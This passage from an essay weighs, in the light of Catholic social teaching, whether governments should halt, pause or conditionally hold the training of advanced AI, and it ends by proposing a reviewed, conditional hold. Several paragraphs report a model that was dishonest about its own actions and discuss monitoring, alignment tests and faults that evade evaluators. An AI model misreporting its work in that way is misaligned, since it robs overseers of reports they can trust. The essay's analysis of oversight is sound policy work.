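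The permanent ban in the Act is harder to reconcile with the Catholic texts. Under the Compendium, decisions made in uncertainty stay open to change, and even Francis lets a project proceed once it has been shown to be safe. A pause that lasts until a regulator has rules is close to what the Compendium recommends. The definition also seems too broad. A system that equals an ordinary person at a broad range of tasks may already exist, depending on which tasks count and who counts as ordinary. The second half of the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, describes the danger much better.

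### Who has authority to decide?

AI companies now mostly decide for themselves whether to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing for expected public share offerings. Such a financial interest could distort the judgment even of executives acting in good faith, which is the problem Aquinas had in mind when he warned that bribes blind even the wise.

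Under subsidiarity, smaller bodies are left only what they can handle well. No company can handle a danger to everyone on Earth, and strictly speaking, no single country can either. An international authority would be the proper body, but none exists with the power to stop a training run. The next level down is national governments, which can at least bind every company on their territory.

Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet-level agency, with a board of expert advisers, to monitor advanced systems for as long as they exist. The agency would need a legal right to see the evidence. METR had to rely on an invitation, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information it chose. Government control has its own weaknesses, since officials who want AI for their armed forces also have a stake in what the agency concludes.

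If the government does nothing, the company still has duties. Aquinas held that subjects share in political prudence, and this applies equally to engineers and executives whom no law restrains. Francis made clear that the Church doesn't claim the decision for itself.

### The case for proceeding

Under paragraph 469 of the Compendium, the government now has to compare all the options, including doing nothing. "Doing nothing" could mean that the government doesn't intervene and the company goes ahead, or that the company doesn't go ahead and the world keeps the AI systems it has. The government should consider both possibilities fully.

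People who want the company to proceed can first argue that a system that speeds up research could bring forward treatments for diseases that kill people every day. If the company delays, nobody will attribute the deaths of patients in the meantime to its caution. Poor countries may benefit most, since medical advice on a phone is more useful where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away.

People also learn things from building a system that they can't learn from planning. OpenAI discovered the dishonesty of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had a model to test. If every developer had stopped a year earlier, researchers would know less about how such failures arise and have fewer chances to practise fixing them. AI can also speed up safety research.

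Safeguards have improved too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that can block the model before staff use it. OpenAI also found the model much harder to trick into misbehaving than an earlier one. When GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, although no law required it to. Supporters can fairly say that the existing system caught the problem.

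A prohibition would create dangers of its own. Some of the work would move to secret laboratories or to countries that ignored the rules. Chips and ideas would keep accumulating, so when the ban ended or someone broke it, progress might come in one large jump instead of in steps that people could study. Officials would also gain the power to decide who may do advanced computing, and some of them would abuse it.

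### The case for halting

The case for halting AI development rests on the fact that humanity could not try again after extinction. People who say that building AI teaches us to control it assume that every failure will be small enough to learn from, and their only evidence for this is the failures so far.

If AI has already doubled the speed of progress, a system that speeds it up further leaves even less time to find faults in the next system. By approving this system, the government may in effect also approve several more that arrive before it can react.

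Dishonest models also weaken the tests everyone relies on. Researchers judge a system partly by what it reports about its own actions, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave them less reason to believe such reports. OpenAI caught that model because its faults were visible, but a more capable one might have faults that are harder to see. Shelving one release did little to slow the company. Zeff reported that it turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

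Supporters of a halt can add that the company has no right to risk other people's lives in this way, just as the hunter had no right to shoot because he was fairly confident that no one was in the bush. A halt would also take away less than it seems to, because doctors and scientists would keep every AI system they use today, and companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones that predict how a drug binds to a protein.

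### What delayed cures weigh

A rough calculation can set an upper limit on how many lives would be lost by waiting for the new system's medical benefits. About 60 million people die each year, or some 0.75% of the 8 billion now alive. If the system ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a far too generous assumption, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by more than 0.75 percentage points.

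A more plausible system might prevent one death in fifty. Delaying it by a year would then mean 1.2 million deaths that it could have prevented, and the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% would only have to believe that a year of safety work could remove a three-hundredth of that risk.

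The deaths of 1.2 million patients would be a disaster by any ordinary standard, and a company that caused them by dithering would have a great deal to answer for. But the figures show that the two sides differ over whether delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a year's delay makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely, it is probably justified despite these deaths, but if it makes no difference, or makes a catastrophe more likely, the patients will have died for nothing. The government therefore has to ask how the year would be used.

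Regulators already keep new drugs from patients until trials have shown that the drugs are reasonably safe. Some patients die who would have lived if they had got a drug sooner, and most people accept this because untested drugs have killed people. The Compendium asks for precautions in proportion to those taken for other risks. By that standard, it would be odd to require years of trials for a new heart drug, which endangers only the people who take it, and none for an AI system that might endanger everyone.

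### When rivals continue

Whether delay helps depends heavily on what other companies do. Suppose four companies are each about to train a system that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If one company stops and the other three carry on as before, that chance falls to about 3.0%, so restraint by one company does some good even if the others ignore it.

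But the others may not carry on as before. If the company that stopped was the most careful, its customers and engineers may go to less careful ones, which may also feel freer to cut corners. If the danger from each of the remaining three rose from 1% to 1.4%, the total would be about 4.1%, slightly worse than if nobody had stopped. Stopping lowers the total only if the danger from each stays below about 1.33%. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so outsiders can't test a company's claim that it must keep building to keep the careful people in front. The claim is also convenient, and all four companies could make it at once, though at least three would be wrong about being the most careful.

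The hunter's rule answers this only in part. A hunter may not shoot at a shape that could be a man, even if three other hunters are about to shoot at it, because each is responsible for his own shot. But the company claims that developing its own AI would make the other companies' AI less dangerous, which is at least possible, while a hunter could not plausibly claim the same about his shot.

An agreement would remove the difficulty, and the companies have said they want one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said much the same about other countries in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories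 all endorsed a slower pace in September, even if that meant less growth. If each company would slow down provided that the others did, a government could meet that condition by binding them all. But it can do this only within its own borders. Binding foreign rivals takes a treaty and some way to check that they keep it, which is why Sanders and Casar would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements.

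### A proportionate measure and a date for review

The comparison rules out two of the options and leaves a conditional hold. The company shouldn't train and use the system on its own schedule, because the threat is credible and the company hasn't yet answered the objections. A permanent ban goes too far, because a future system might be controllable and might save a great many people.

The government could forbid the training run until the company has secured its computers and arranged for continuous monitoring. Outside reviewers with full access would then have to accept the company's safety argument before anyone used the system for AI research, and again before release. Existing models would stay on sale, and work on narrow medical systems would continue. The government would put the same conditions on every company under its law and try to get other countries to adopt them.

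OpenAI took a similar step on a small scale that summer, when it paused certain training runs for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It then continued with smaller work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. The pause was proportionate in form, since it fell hardest on the riskiest work and ended when the company had made specific improvements. But OpenAI set the conditions itself and decided that it had met them.

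The hold becomes a halt if no company can satisfy the reviewers, and people who think the danger is remote will find it far too strict. They would have to show at the second step that the threat isn't credible or is too unlikely to matter. People who want a complete halt will say that reviewers can miss things, which is true, and that even one miss is unacceptable with a system this dangerous. For them, the hold is safe enough only if the reviewers are willing to refuse approval, perhaps for many years.

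Both Catholic texts require the government to reconsider as evidence comes in, and the pace of AI progress affects how soon it must do so. METR estimates that the past year saw roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. A government that used to review its rules every twelve months would now have to review them every six to keep up with the same amount of change. If progress were actually three times as fast as before, which Bot Mutiny says would not surprise METR, the government would have to review them every four months.

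Certain events should also trigger a review. Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is met when the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 6 November 2026, when Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" cross this threshold, Cotra wrote that it appeared to have done so already. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A public rule would need an outside body to decide when a company has crossed such a threshold.

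The government also has to decide in advance what happens if the evidence is still unclear on the review date. Under Francis's rule the hold continues, because the company hasn't met its burden of proof. Renewing the hold once or twice is reasonable. But if the government renews it year after year while nobody pays for the research that could end it, the government repeats the mistake of the council that kept commissioning studies while the town went without water. It should therefore fund that research from the first day of the hold and publish what result would let the company proceed.
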